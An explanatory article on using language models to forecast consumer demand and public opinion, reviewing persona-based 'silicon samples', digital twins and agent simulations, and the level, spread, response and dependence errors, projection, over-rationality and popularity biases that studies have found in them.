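# Errors AI Agents Make When Predicting Human Demand and Behavior

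## How language models are used to forecast what people will choose

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Since 2022, researchers, and later companies, have used language models to forecast what people will choose, such as how many shoppers will buy a new toothpaste, what share of adults will back a tax, or which candidate will carry a state. A forecast may replace a survey or sales trial, or help someone decide whether to pay for one. Most of these are aggregate forecasts, which predict the behavior of a whole population rather than of any one person.

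Different users need forecasts of different quantities. A manufacturer wants a market share, the fraction of purchases in a category that will go to its product. A pollster wants survey percentages. A government wants to know how behavior will shift after a new rule. A shop wants a demand curve, which gives the share or number of people who would buy at each possible price.

A demand curve is based on willingness to pay, the highest price a person would pay for a product. At exactly that price, the person is indifferent between buying and not buying (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026, *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*). Someone with a willingness to pay of $3.50 buys at $3 but not at $4. The demand curve shows, for each price, how many people have a willingness to pay at least that high. It slopes downward because a seller who wants more buyers has to lower the price to reach people who value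 the product less.

Price elasticity is the percentage change in quantity bought when the price rises by 1%. With an elasticity of −2, a 1% price rise reduces the quantity sold by about 2%, so revenue falls, while with an elasticity of −0.5 it reduces the quantity by about 0.5%, so revenue rises. A seller who mistakes one case for the other will move the price in the wrong direction.

### Getting a forecast out of a model

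The simplest way to forecast people's choices with a language model is to describe the population and the question, then ask for a number or the percentage of people who would pick each option. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) did this in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 100 opinion questions that the Pew Research Center had already put to Americans. Each question had five answer options along a scale, and the model gave probabilities for all five in a single call. The average total variation distance between forecast and survey was 0.22, meaning that about 22% of the forecast answers would have to move to a different option to match the survey.

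The persona method imitates a survey. The forecaster writes a list of personas, which are descriptions of people (age, income, party and so on), often copying the traits of real respondents. The model answers the question once as each persona, and the forecaster counts the answers. The output, known as synthetic respondents or a silicon sample, looks like an ordinary survey file, and an analyst can break it down by age or party. Jang and colleagues also tested this method on the same 100 questions, using 100 personas that combined race, sex, age, education, income and party. The distance from the real survey was 0.46, about twice the distance when the model was asked directly. Matching the personas to the people who had answered each question did not reduce the distance (0.48).

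The counting step explains why, because it works only if each call resembles a random draw from the answers such a person might give. Suppose 60% of middle-aged Democrats with a degree favor some measure. A persona with those traits should then say yes in about 60% of calls. If the model returns its single most likely answer every time, the count comes out at 100%. Jang and colleagues repeated the same persona and question 50 times, and in 57% of the pairs they checked, the model gave the same answer every time. When they shuffled the answer options and reworded the question from call to call, the error fell from 0.46 to 0.36, which was still much worse than the direct question.

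Some forecasters avoid the random draw by asking the model for probabilities for each persona. The polling firm Verasight did this before the November 2026 midterms, as it describes in *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* It drew 1,000 personas per state from a table of 21 million combinations of traits, which it had adjusted to the 2024 election result, and took vote probabilities for each persona from OpenAI's GPT-6-sol. Others build digital twins, each a persona made from one real person's earlier answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested twins built from more than 500 earlier answers per person. Over 19 studies and 164 outcomes, the correlation between twin and human averaged 0.20, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model without the personal data. These results concern predictions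 about individuals, and an aggregate forecast can still be accurate if the individual errors cancel out.

Errors in simulated people's answers often do not cancel out, and adding personas does not make them. In a human poll, ten times as many respondents cut the random sampling error by about two thirds. When Morris, Leff and Enns increased the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7. All the personas share the remaining error because one model wrote all their answers.

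In the most elaborate method, the simulated people affect one another. Each agent gets a persona and a memory, then acts in rounds by reading what others have posted, talking, buying or traveling. At the end, the forecaster records the outcome, such as how many agents adopted a product or where opinion settled. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) covers platforms that range from 25 characters in a sandbox town to a simulated society of more than 10,000 agents with jobs and journeys. The method is appealing because some outcomes, such as fads and panics, depend on who sees what others do, which a tally of separate answers cannot capture. But a small error in one agent's response becomes an input for the next agent, and over many rounds it may grow or pull the whole crowd toward one opinion. Taillandier and colleagues see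 uses for such simulations in games, teaching and the search for hypotheses, but they judge precise numerical prediction by unconstrained models to be methodologically unsupported.

### Early history and present users

The idea of using language models to simulate people took shape in two papers in 2022. In August, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai's *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) repeated classic experiments on human subjects with simulated participants who differed only in surname and title (Mr, Ms or Mx). Since a model might have read about the originals, they altered the details in three of the four studies. A month later, Argyle, Busby, Fulda and colleagues introduced the term "silicon sampling" in *Out of One, Many* (2022), which the journal *Political Analysis* published in 2023. They turned thousands of respondents to the American National Election Studies,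 a long-running academic survey, into short written backstories and had OpenAI's GPT-3 predict each one's vote. The predictions matched the respondents' real votes about 90% of the time. They argued that a model's biases vary by group much as people's attitudes do, so the right backstory leads the model to express the attitudes of the matching group.

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) proposed *homo silicus* as a companion to *homo economicus*, the idealized rational chooser of economic theory. Researchers give a language model money, information and preferences, put it in a situation, and see what it does. One test reuses a 1986 question about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm, which about 82% of the original respondents called unfair. Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 the question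 with political personas from socialist to libertarian and price rises of several sizes. Left-leaning personas and those facing bigger rises objected more, as one would expect, but in about half the combinations of persona and price rise, all 100 answers were the same. Horton and colleagues recommend such simulations mainly as cheap pilots for experiments on people.

In *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 the personas of real election-study respondents and asked how those people felt about social and political groups. The synthetic answers varied far less than the real ones, and the same prompt gave different results at different times over three months.

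None of this has held back the market, in large part because of cost. In *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* (AM 920 The Answer), a machine learning researcher cites a provider that charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people. In July 2026 the start-up Simile raised $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion to build AI twins that companies survey in place of customers (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers*). Its rival Aaru sells forecasts from simulated populations. Aaru's co-founder Ned Koh, who has a commercial interest in the claim, told Roytburg (2026, *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients*) that these forecasts beat surveys of humans. Political campaigns are also prospective customers, and *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) discusses focus groups made up entirely of simulated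 voters.

Established firms are also testing the method. The consumer-goods maker Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs compared synthetic shoppers with 9,300 human respondents in 57 surveys about personal-care products, and reported that the synthetic shoppers achieved about 90% of the reliability of a human survey. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the study compared the synthetic answers with people's answers to hypothetical questions and did not check them against purchases. The Pew Research Center experiments with synthetic respondents for its own learning and does not report their answers as public opinion.

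### The model's own choice and its forecast

A model asked which of two toothpastes it would pick gives its own choice, while a model asked what share of American shoppers would pick each gives a forecast that can be checked against human behavior. The model's own choice matters when an agent shops for somebody, and it is the main concern of Reusens and colleagues. A model may do well at one task and badly at the other, yet studies of both kinds often appear side by side as evidence about "AI consumers". Horton and colleagues explicitly separate the two, using models as tools for studying people and leaving the models' own behavior to others.

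A persona prompt such as "You are a 45-year-old nurse; which toothpaste do you choose?" is worded as a request for the model's own choice, but it is used to predict what a person would choose. The choice the model would make without a persona can therefore affect the forecast. Horton and colleagues found such defaults in a game where one player divides money between two people. With no instructions about character, some models chose the largest total payoff and others tended to be selfish. Instructing a model to care only about equality, or only about itself, changed its choice accordingly. Explicit instructions like these can override the default, but it is much less certain that a persona like "45-year-old nurse" does.

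A model's defaults and its forecasts both come from training, which has two main phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text. Horton and colleagues see two sources of social knowledge in this text, which are ordinary people discussing what to buy, how to bargain and what to do when prices rise, and the published findings of social science, which a model may simply recite. Taillandier and colleagues stress that English-speaking and Western sources are heavily overrepresented. In post-training, developers tune the model on examples of good answers and often on human ratings of its replies. Rewarding the single best answer makes sense for an assistant, but it works less well when the model stands in for a population, because the less common answers matter too. Jang and colleagues traced the effect in OLMo-2, an open model with a public version from each stage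 of training. They asked it for answers in stated proportions, such as 70% A and 30% B. The distance from the target was 0.24 after pretraining and rose with each stage of post-training, to 0.32, 0.41 and then 0.44. Extra pretraining on other text did not cause similar damage in a different model, Qwen2.5. The models were small, and each stage builds on the one before, so the comparison can't show which stage caused the damage.

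### Four ways to be wrong

A level error is a wrong average, such as a forecast of 55% when the truth is 40%. This is the error that headlines report. Its size depends heavily on the question and can differ by group. Morris and colleagues' simulated panel came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, a question pollsters ask constantly, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or more obscure questions. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and five co-authors, 2026, for Pew) found synthetic surveys especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults.

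A spread error is too little variety around the average. On a five-point scale, an average of 3 can mean that everybody is lukewarm, or that half the public loves the product and half hates it. A company can build a business on the half that loves it only in the second case. Differences between groups are a separate matter from variety within a group, and the evidence conflicts on whether models exaggerate or understate them. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith et al., 2026) reports that synthetic respondents in the Pew experiments exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers nearly universal. In Verasight's Senate forecasts, the differences ran in the right direction but were too small.

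A response error occurs when simulated people react wrongly to a change, such as a new price, message or rule. Amazon researchers and academic co-authors found this error when they simulated a real trial of new features on the company's delivery options. *Agentic Economic Modeling* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the simulated customers' choices often shifted in the right direction but by the wrong amount, and that the forecast needed some real regional data to correct the size of the shift.

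A dependence error is a mistake about how one person's answers are linked or how different people's choices are linked. Suppose half of all shoppers would buy a coffee machine and half would buy a milk frother, and a forecast gets both numbers right. The forecast has the correct marginal distributions, meaning the spread of answers to each question taken alone. But the share who would buy both could still be anything from zero to 50%, and a shop that plans to sell the two as a bundle needs to know that share. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) is named for this failure. Dependence errors also distort regression coefficients, which measure how strongly a trait goes with an answer. In Bisbee and colleagues' data, according to the online review *AI-generated survey data*, 48% of the coefficients were wrong and 32% changed sign. Links between people affect the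 risk that sales will be far from the average. If 1,000 shoppers each decide by their own coin flip, sales will almost always land between about 450 and 550. If they copy one another, sales of 200 or 800 are quite possible, with the same average.

How much an error matters depends on the decision. Suppose 60% of customers would buy a product at $3 and 40% would buy it at $4. In forecast A the shares are 70% and 50%, and in forecast B they are 60% and 58%. Revenue per customer is the price times the share who buy. The elasticities in the table use percentage changes relative to the midpoint of the two values.

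| | Buy at $3 | Buy at $4 | Revenue per customer at $3 | Revenue per customer at $4 | Price elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 60% | 40% | $1.80 | $1.60 | −1.4 |
| Forecast A | 70% | 50% | $2.10 | $2.00 | −1.2 |
| Forecast B | 60% | 58% | $1.80 | $2.32 | −0.1 |

Forecast A is 10 points too high at both prices, but it correctly predicts the 20-point drop between them. A seller who relies on it charges $3, which is the better price. Forecast B is exactly right at $3 but predicts a drop of only 2 points at $4. A seller who relies on it charges $4, expects $2.32 per customer and takes in $1.60, which is 11% less than $3 would have earned. Yet B has the slightly smaller average miss, at 9 points against 10. Root-mean-square error, which weights large misses more heavily, ranks the two correctly here (about 12.7 for B, 10 for A), but it also ignores prices and could as easily have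 ranked them wrongly.

Level errors can still do harm. A shop that charged $3 and used forecast A to stock up for 1,000 customers would order 700 units and sell 600. A forecast that overstated demand by the same amount at both prices would make $4 look better if that amount were more than 20 points. The table also leaves out what the goods cost the seller. If each unit costs 75 cents, $3 is still more profitable than $4 ($1.35 per customer against $1.30), but forecast A would lead the seller to pick $4.

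## Projection: forecasting people from the model's own choices

Projection means relying on one's own choices to forecast other people's. It mostly causes level errors, because it shifts the forecast from what the public would do toward what the forecaster would do. Psychologists studied projection in people for decades before anyone looked for it in language models, and their experiments show what a convincing test needs.

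### Projection in people

In 1977 the psychologists Ross, Greene and House gave students short stories that each ended in a choice. The students said which option they would take and estimated how many other people would do the same. Students who chose an option gave higher estimates of how common it was than students who rejected it, which the psychologists called the false consensus effect. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023), in *Failures in Forecasting*, cite a review that found the effect in 45 studies from the following decade.

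The effect does not prove that anybody is making a mistake, because a person who knows nothing else about the public still has their own choice as evidence. Someone who loves jazz has some reason to guess that jazz is popular, and the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued around 1990 that such projection can be rational.

In an experiment published in *Management Science*, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch tested whether people's own fatigue affects their predictions of others' choices. Workers did a tedious task and then stated how much more of it they would do for extra pay. Half had done 5 rounds and were fresh, and half had done 20 and were tired. A separate group of predictors did the same task and earned money for guessing the workers' answers correctly. The average guess was accurate when predictors and workers were equally fresh or equally tired. Fresh predictors overestimated tired workers' willingness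 by about 50%, and tired predictors underestimated fresh workers' willingness by about 21%. Projection accounts for only about half of the 50%, because fresh predictors also did not yet know how tiresome the task would become.

Predictors who were fresh guessed accurately about fresh workers. Once tired, the same people lowered that guess by about 19%, even though they had been fresh shortly before and knew what it was like. The change made their guess less accurate and cost them money.

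### A formula for the pull

A simple formula describes projection in a model:

forecast = (1 − w) × true share + w × model's own share

Projection can be modeled as a weighted average of the share of people who would pick an option and the share of the time the model picks it when asked to choose. The weight on the model's share, w, runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (the forecast equals the model's own share). Suppose 30% of people would pick an option, the model picks it 95% of the time, and w is 0.4. The forecast is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 95% = 18% + 38% = 56%, so the model predicts that most people would pick an option that only a minority would. Any w above about 0.31 would push this forecast past half.

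The error equals w times the gap between the model's share and the true share, here 0.4 × 65 = 26 points. On questions where the model and the public agree, w causes no error, so a company that checks a model only on such questions will see good forecasts and learn nothing about w.

With the persona method w is in effect 1, and accuracy depends on how far the personas move the model away from its default.

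A single wrong forecast cannot establish projection, because a forecast of 56% could also be an uninformed guess near the middle. A correlation between a model's choices and its forecasts across many questions does not establish it either. The model learned from text that people wrote, so on a question where most people say yes, a perfectly accurate model might say yes itself and also forecast that most people will.

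Evidence of projection would be a forecast that moves with the model's own answer while the true share stays fixed. Suppose 30% of people pick the first option on each of two questions, while the model picks it 95% of the time on one and 5% on the other. If the forecast puts a weight w of 0.4 on the model's own choices and the rest on the true share, the forecasts are 56% and 20%. Dividing that 36-point gap by the 90-point gap in the model's choices recovers w. With hundreds of questions, a regression of the forecast on both the true share and the model's share estimates the same weight. A better test would change the model's own answer to one question without telling it anything new about people, as Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch did with human predictors by tiring them.

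Dawes's argument also applies to models. A model's default answer contains some information about the people who wrote its training text, so an uncertain forecaster may benefit from giving it some weight. Doing so is a mistake only if less weight would have produced smaller errors.

### False consensus in language models

Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, gave four of the 1977 stories to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, LLaMA 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. In one story, students vote on whether to write term papers alone or in groups of three with a shared grade. In another, a driver with a faulty speeding ticket can pay or contest it. Each model answered as 40 invented undergraduates, split evenly between Koreans and Americans and between men and women.

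When the models chose freely, all 40 characters picked the same option in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and story. The standard analysis needs people who chose each option, so Choi and colleagues assigned the choice. They told the model that it had picked one option, asked how many people would agree, and then repeated the question with the other option. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the two estimates of the same option's share. The last row averages the four stories.

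| Story | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | LLaMA 2 | Mixtral | Students, 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term paper: alone or in a group | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 21.5 |
| Supermarket: sign or not sign | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 |
| Traffic ticket: pay or contest | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
| Space program: vote for or against | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 17.2 |
| Average | 7.8 | 13.7 | 7.5 | 13.5 | 19.3 |

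All four models showed a statistically significant gap in three of the four stories, though it was usually smaller than the students' gap. If an assigned choice counts as an own share of 100% for that option, the average gaps correspond to a w of roughly 0.08 to 0.14 for the models and 0.19 for the students.

The design meets the main requirement because the question never changes, which holds the true share fixed. Its weakness is that the "own" choice came from the prompt. Choi and colleagues report that the effect also appeared among free choices where the characters split, but the main numbers measure how a forecast reacts to a sentence about what the model chose. When they added reasons against the assigned choice to the supermarket story, the gap reversed, from 25.5 to −29.5 for Claude 3 Opus and from 40.5 to −33.0 for Mixtral. Reasoning unrelated to the story raised LLaMA 2's gap from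 1.0 to 37.0. These results look more like sensitivity to whatever the prompt has just said than like a stable preference affecting the forecast.

The traffic ticket story is also evidence against the idea that a model's own default choice strongly influences its predictions. GPT-4, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral contested the ticket in all 40 free choices, yet all three estimated that most people would pay, whichever choice they had been assigned. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut GPT-4's gap on the space program from 20.0 to 0.3. But when GPT-4 had to reason and then reconsider its reasoning, its supermarket gap grew from 8.3 to 24.5, so more reasoning does not reliably reduce the gap.

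Few other studies come as close to the standard. Most compare people's choices with the model's own choices, or with its choices as a persona. They can show that the model's own share is far from the true share, which is one part of a projection error, but they cannot measure w. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's direct forecasts were about twice as accurate as its answers as personas, which suggests that w is often well below 1 when the question is direct.

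### Treating people as more rational than they are

The best documented difference between models' choices and human choices is in how rational they are. If people are offered either $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $12, many would take the $5. The gamble is worth $6 on average, so someone who always chose the highest expected value would take the gamble.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, tested how models predict people's choices between gambles, using 9,831 pairs that had each been answered by at least 15 people. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two versions of Llama 3. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting a participant's choice, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the expected-value rule, compared with 0.48 for people's real choices. More capable models generally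 followed the rule more closely, with correlations ranging from 0.57 for the smaller Llama 3 to 0.93 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.94 for GPT-4o.

Part of the difference arises because, with step-by-step reasoning, the models gave the same prediction every time, so each forecast had everyone taking the same gamble. Such a forecast can match a yes-or-no rule much more closely than a 60–40 split among real people can. However, Liu and colleagues also asked for the percentage who would choose each gamble, and those forecasts followed the rule only slightly less closely.

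Reasoning raised the correlation between GPT-4 Turbo's forecasts and people's actual choices from 0.60 to 0.64, so the model ranked the gambles somewhat better. But the typical error (RMSE) in its forecasts of the share choosing a gamble rose from about 37 to 40 points, and the error grew more for both Llama models. Asking a model to reason could therefore make its forecasts worse for someone who needs the size of demand rather than a ranking of products.

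When GPT-4o simulated a participant, its choices had a correlation of 0.90 with the expected-value rule, close to the 0.94 for its predictions about others. Projection would produce that pattern, but so would a general belief, learned from text, that people maximize value, applied to any decision maker. Liu and colleagues had the model's choices, its forecasts and the share of people who chose each option for the same gambles, so they could have regressed the forecasts on the model's choices while holding the human share fixed. The correlations they report do not hold it fixed. When they asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had done.

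One proposed explanation for why the models overestimate human rationality is their training data. Editing removes errors from books and articles, so the text shows more careful reasoning than daily life does. People also expect others to be more rational than they are. When GPT-4o inferred people's preferences from their choices, its inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with human ones. The models may have learned how people interpret one another, which is a poor guide to how people behave. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures describe an old generation.

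Studies of investors give similar results. In *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, Yee and Sharma tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro in eight experiments with invented financial data. One experiment measured loss aversion, the extra weight that people give to losses over equal gains. The human benchmark is 2.25, which means that, ignoring the curvature of the value function, a person accepts a coin flip that could lose $100 only if it could win at least $225. The models scored lower, between 1.12 and 1.90. Another experiment measured the disposition effect, people's habit of selling investments that have risen and keeping those that have fallen. The human ratio was 1.6, and the models' ranged from 0.01 to 0.21.

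*Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters* (Yee and Koh, 2026) gives a fuller account of what appear to be the same experiments. Its baseline is a prompt that describes an analytical investor who decides by expected value, so rational behavior under that prompt is weak evidence of how a model would behave with no instruction. The disposition ratios near zero are also hard to interpret. The ratio is usually defined as the rate of selling winners divided by the rate of selling losers, so a neutral investor scores 1. Scores near zero would mean that the simulated investors sold almost nothing but losers, the reverse of the human habit, but Yee and Koh describe the effect as near zero. The baseline was more biased than people on two of the eight measures. The models' ranges for uncertain quantities were too narrow more often than people's, and arbitrary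 starting numbers influenced their estimates more.

Studies find that real investors buy more of a stock when it suddenly attracts attention. *Too Smart to be Human* (Garcia, 2026), a set of slides for a January 2026 workshop, describes simulated investors who traded for 252 days and instead bought 45% less after a stock went viral. *GLEES Implementation Details*, an unsigned technical appendix that matches this design, lists 96 agents running on GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. The viral shock raised mentions of two "meme stocks", AMC and GameStop, from a few hundred to at least 45,000.

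The appendix also points to a more mundane explanation for part of the drop. Two of the six personas were told to avoid viral stocks or to avoid AMC and GameStop by name, and one of them, the dividend seeker, reduced its buying most. The persona told that it feared missing out barely reacted, and 61% of its stated reasons for holding cited a jump in transaction costs. The simulation included no human traders for comparison. The finding is a warning about simulated demand, but the 45% figure may be due as much to costs and instructions as to any built-in skepticism about hype. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports a related tendency, with markets of model traders barely forming price bubbles.

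### Biases that models reproduce

In other experiments, models often show human biases. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave models nine published experiments on operations management, the study of how firms run stock, queues and supply chains. In one, people who must decide how much to stock before they know demand typically order too little of a high-profit product and too much of a low-profit one. In another, people order more when they finance the stock themselves than when customers pay in advance, even though the economics are the same. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and several Llama and Qwen models largely reproduced the direction and statistical significance of these effects.

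The models matched the full distribution of human answers much less well. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how many answers would have to change, and by how much, to make the two distributions the same. The gaps were sizable even for the strongest models, partly because the simulated answers had the wrong spread. Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap in some experiments and widened it in others. These results don't fit well with the simple view that models are hyper-rational, although most of the experiments are well known and may have been described in the models' training data.

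Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, studied status quo bias, the preference for an option because it is already in place. About 1,100 people chatted with a bot and then made a choice in a scenario dating from 1988. When an even division of a highway safety budget was the current arrangement, 14% chose a 60–40 division. When 60–40 was the current arrangement, 51% chose it. A scenario about university jobs showed a smaller effect, and one about investments showed none.

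GPT-4.1 then simulated each participant, using that person's demographic details and the chat so far. It showed a significant bias in the same four of six test conditions as the participants, and in neither of the other two. So a model can reproduce people's biased choices in aggregate, at least in terms of which conditions produce a bias.

The size of the simulated bias was often far from its size in people. Pilli and Nallur measured it with Cohen's h, which compares two percentages and treats 0.5 as a medium effect. For the job scenario after a simple chat, people scored 0.46 and GPT-4.1 scored 2.78, which is about the difference between 1% and 99%. For the budget scenario, people scored 0.78 and GPT-4.1 scored 1.50. An analyst using these results would correctly predict whether a default setting would influence customers but would be badly misled about how many.

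GPT-4.1 also learned little from the individual participants. It predicted their choices with a precision of up to 0.69, but replacing their chat replies with random text lowered that figure only slightly. When the researchers removed the participants and presented only the scenario, GPT-4.1 still gave biased answers. The bias seems to come from the model's own response to the scenario. It happened to run in the same direction as the public's bias, so projection can look like insight into people.

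Pilli and Nallur measured the share of a model's biases that people also showed. With a plain instruction to act as a participant, GPT-4.1 scored a perfect 1.0, while GPT-5, the newer model, did worst with a score of 0. Asking for natural, everyday answers raised GPT-5's score to 0.5. This fits the finding by Liu and colleagues that reasoning moves models toward textbook choices, but six test conditions are too few to show a trend.

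More recent models also don't act like strict calculators when they choose for themselves. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to choose between a standard and a premium version of 100 products. Cues such as "a small treat" made the average model more than twice as likely to pick the premium version as cues such as "a practical purchase". Paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised premium choices by 36%, although the buyer kept the unspent money either way. Human shoppers show context effects in the same direction, but only 26% of the combinations of model and cue shifted the weights the model placed on both price and quality as theory predicts for people.

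The models also leaned toward premium products by default. With no cue, their rate of premium choices was 2.8 times closer to their rate under treat-like cues than to their rate under practical cues. Sun and colleagues did not ask the models to forecast shoppers' choices, so their study does not show whether this default would raise such forecasts. It would still raise a company's estimate of premium demand if the company counted the models' own choices as demand.

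### What behavioral profiles change

One way to try to correct a model that is too rational by default is to tell it to be less rational. Yee and Koh wrote short profiles of biased investors, such as one who finds losses especially painful or one who values the wisdom of the crowd. The table compares results under the rational profile with results under the profile designed to induce each bias, averaged over their four models.

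| Measure | Rational profile | Biased profile | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 1.12 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| Rate of following the crowd | 61% | 90% | 70% |
| Weight on recent trends in forecasts | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Pull of an arbitrary starting number | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Disposition ratio | 0.06 | 0.21 | 1.60 |

The profiles move choices, but for the first three measures they move them too far. Pilli and Nallur also found an overshoot when they told GPT-4.1 to be highly susceptible to cognitive biases. Its status quo effect rose to 2.77 even in the investment scenario, where people had shown almost none.

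A forecaster could mix rational and biased profiles to match the human average. If the average of a mix is the weighted average of its profiles, the simulated population needs about 60% biased profiles to match people on loss aversion, 31% on following the crowd, and 36% on recent trends. No single mix works for all three, and the forecaster can calculate each one only after measuring the people the simulation was meant to replace. A population built from two profiles would also tend to form two clumps, so it would reproduce human variety poorly. No mix works for the last two rows, because both profiles fall on the same side of the human figure.

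## Popularity and familiarity mistaken for demand

The popularity heuristic means judging how much people want something by how well known it is or how often people mention it. This can distort forecasts, and language models are prone to it because they learn about products and opinions mostly from what people write.

### Mentions and purchases

In 2013 Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, used the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how often text describes something and how often it happens. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed". They attribute the gap to writers leaving out what readers already know and dwelling on what readers will find interesting.

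In the United States in 2006, cars had about 4.3 million crashes, motorcycles about 101,000 and airplanes 83. Ranking the three by number of mentions would correctly put cars first, but it would put airplanes ahead of motorcycles, which had more than 1,200 times as many crashes.

People review a new drink or complain about a famous chain, but few write that they bought their usual brand again or that they never drink coffee. A model trained on this text can learn that a brand is famous without learning what share of adults buy it, or in which states.

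In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (2020), Shwartz and Choi found that early models overestimated very rare events, which amplified the reporting bias in their training text. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues found that very large models such as GPT-3 could overcome it when asked for the typical colors of objects. But typical colors are common knowledge, while ordinary writing seldom includes the share of adults who bought from a certain chain last year.

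### Verasight's coffee study

*LLMs Misread Real Consumer Behavior* (Morris and Leff, 2025) reports a September 2025 test by Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in showing that simulated respondents fall short. Verasight asked a nationally representative sample of 1,519 American adults about coffee brands, their coffee habits and six invented autumn drinks. Morris and Leff then wrote a persona for each respondent, covering traits such as age, race, education, income and state, and had OpenAI's GPT-5 answer the same questions in the role of each persona. The simulated percentages differed from the real ones by 19.8 points on average, compared with 3.0 points in the company's first test, which used political questions.

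| | Survey | GPT-5 personas |
|---|---|---|
| Has heard of Starbucks | 91% | 100% |
| Has heard of Dunkin' | 87% | 100% |
| Bought a coffee from Dunkin' in the past year | 47% | 92% |
| Drinks coffee at least once a day | 56% | 91% |
| Never drinks coffee | 17% | 0% |

The first two rows are weak evidence of a popularity heuristic, because a model that always returns a persona's most likely answer would also reach 100%.

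Returning the most likely answer is a weaker explanation for the Dunkin' purchases, because it could turn a true purchase rate of 47% into a prediction of 92% only if nearly everybody belonged to a group in which slightly more than half had bought. GPT-5 more likely treated a well-known chain as one that nearly everyone buys from. Each persona included the respondent's state, so the model could have predicted fewer purchases where Dunkin' has few shops.

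Fame does not explain all of the errors. GPT-5 also exaggerated how often people drink coffee of any brand. It overestimated awareness of Peet's Coffee, a smaller regional chain, by 25.5 points, about twice its error for Dunkin'. One reason may be that people who have never heard of Peet's don't write about it. The six invented drinks had no reputation, yet 66% of the personas chose the same one, a pumpkin latte with toasted marshmallow. Among real respondents, four of the drinks each drew between 18% and 21%.

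Morris and Leff also tried GPT-5 digital twins, whose personas included each person's coffee habits and recent visits to Starbucks. The average error fell from 20 points to 9 on a question about Starbucks' prices and from 18 to 11 on the invented drinks. The twins also rated how likely they were to recommend Starbucks, Dunkin', Folgers and Maxwell House. Market researchers use such ratings to calculate a net promoter score, which is the share of people who give 9 or 10 out of 10 minus the share who give 6 or less. The twins' scores were too low for all four brands, by an average of 18 points, even though GPT-5 had overestimated how many people had bought from a famous brand.

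### Brands that models name and brands that they pick

Three studies from 2026 help explain why fame raises some answers and lowers others. All three measure models' own choices, not their forecasts of what people will buy, so they are evidence only about the mechanism.

Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product and service. The models usually answered Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one and then pick. The most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 of the 42 categories. For example, the models most often named Delta but picked Singapore Airlines, and named Walmart but picked Aldi. The named brands were market leaders, and the picks were mostly smaller brands with a specialist following.

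Parikh traced the change through the training stages of three open models. After pretraining, the models already linked the recommended brands with sentences that give advice. The largest shift toward those brands, between 11 and 24 points, came when developers trained the models on pairs of answers with one marked as better. Those pairs contained almost no brand comparisons. Parikh suspects that the preference for these brands comes from the other AI models that judged the answers, but the evidence is partial.

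In a forecast for running shoes, the popularity heuristic would therefore lead a model to overestimate Nike's market share, while projecting its own pick would lead it to overestimate Brooks's. Parikh did not ask for market shares, so it is unclear which error is larger. A company that counts personas' picks as demand could make either mistake, depending on how it words the question.

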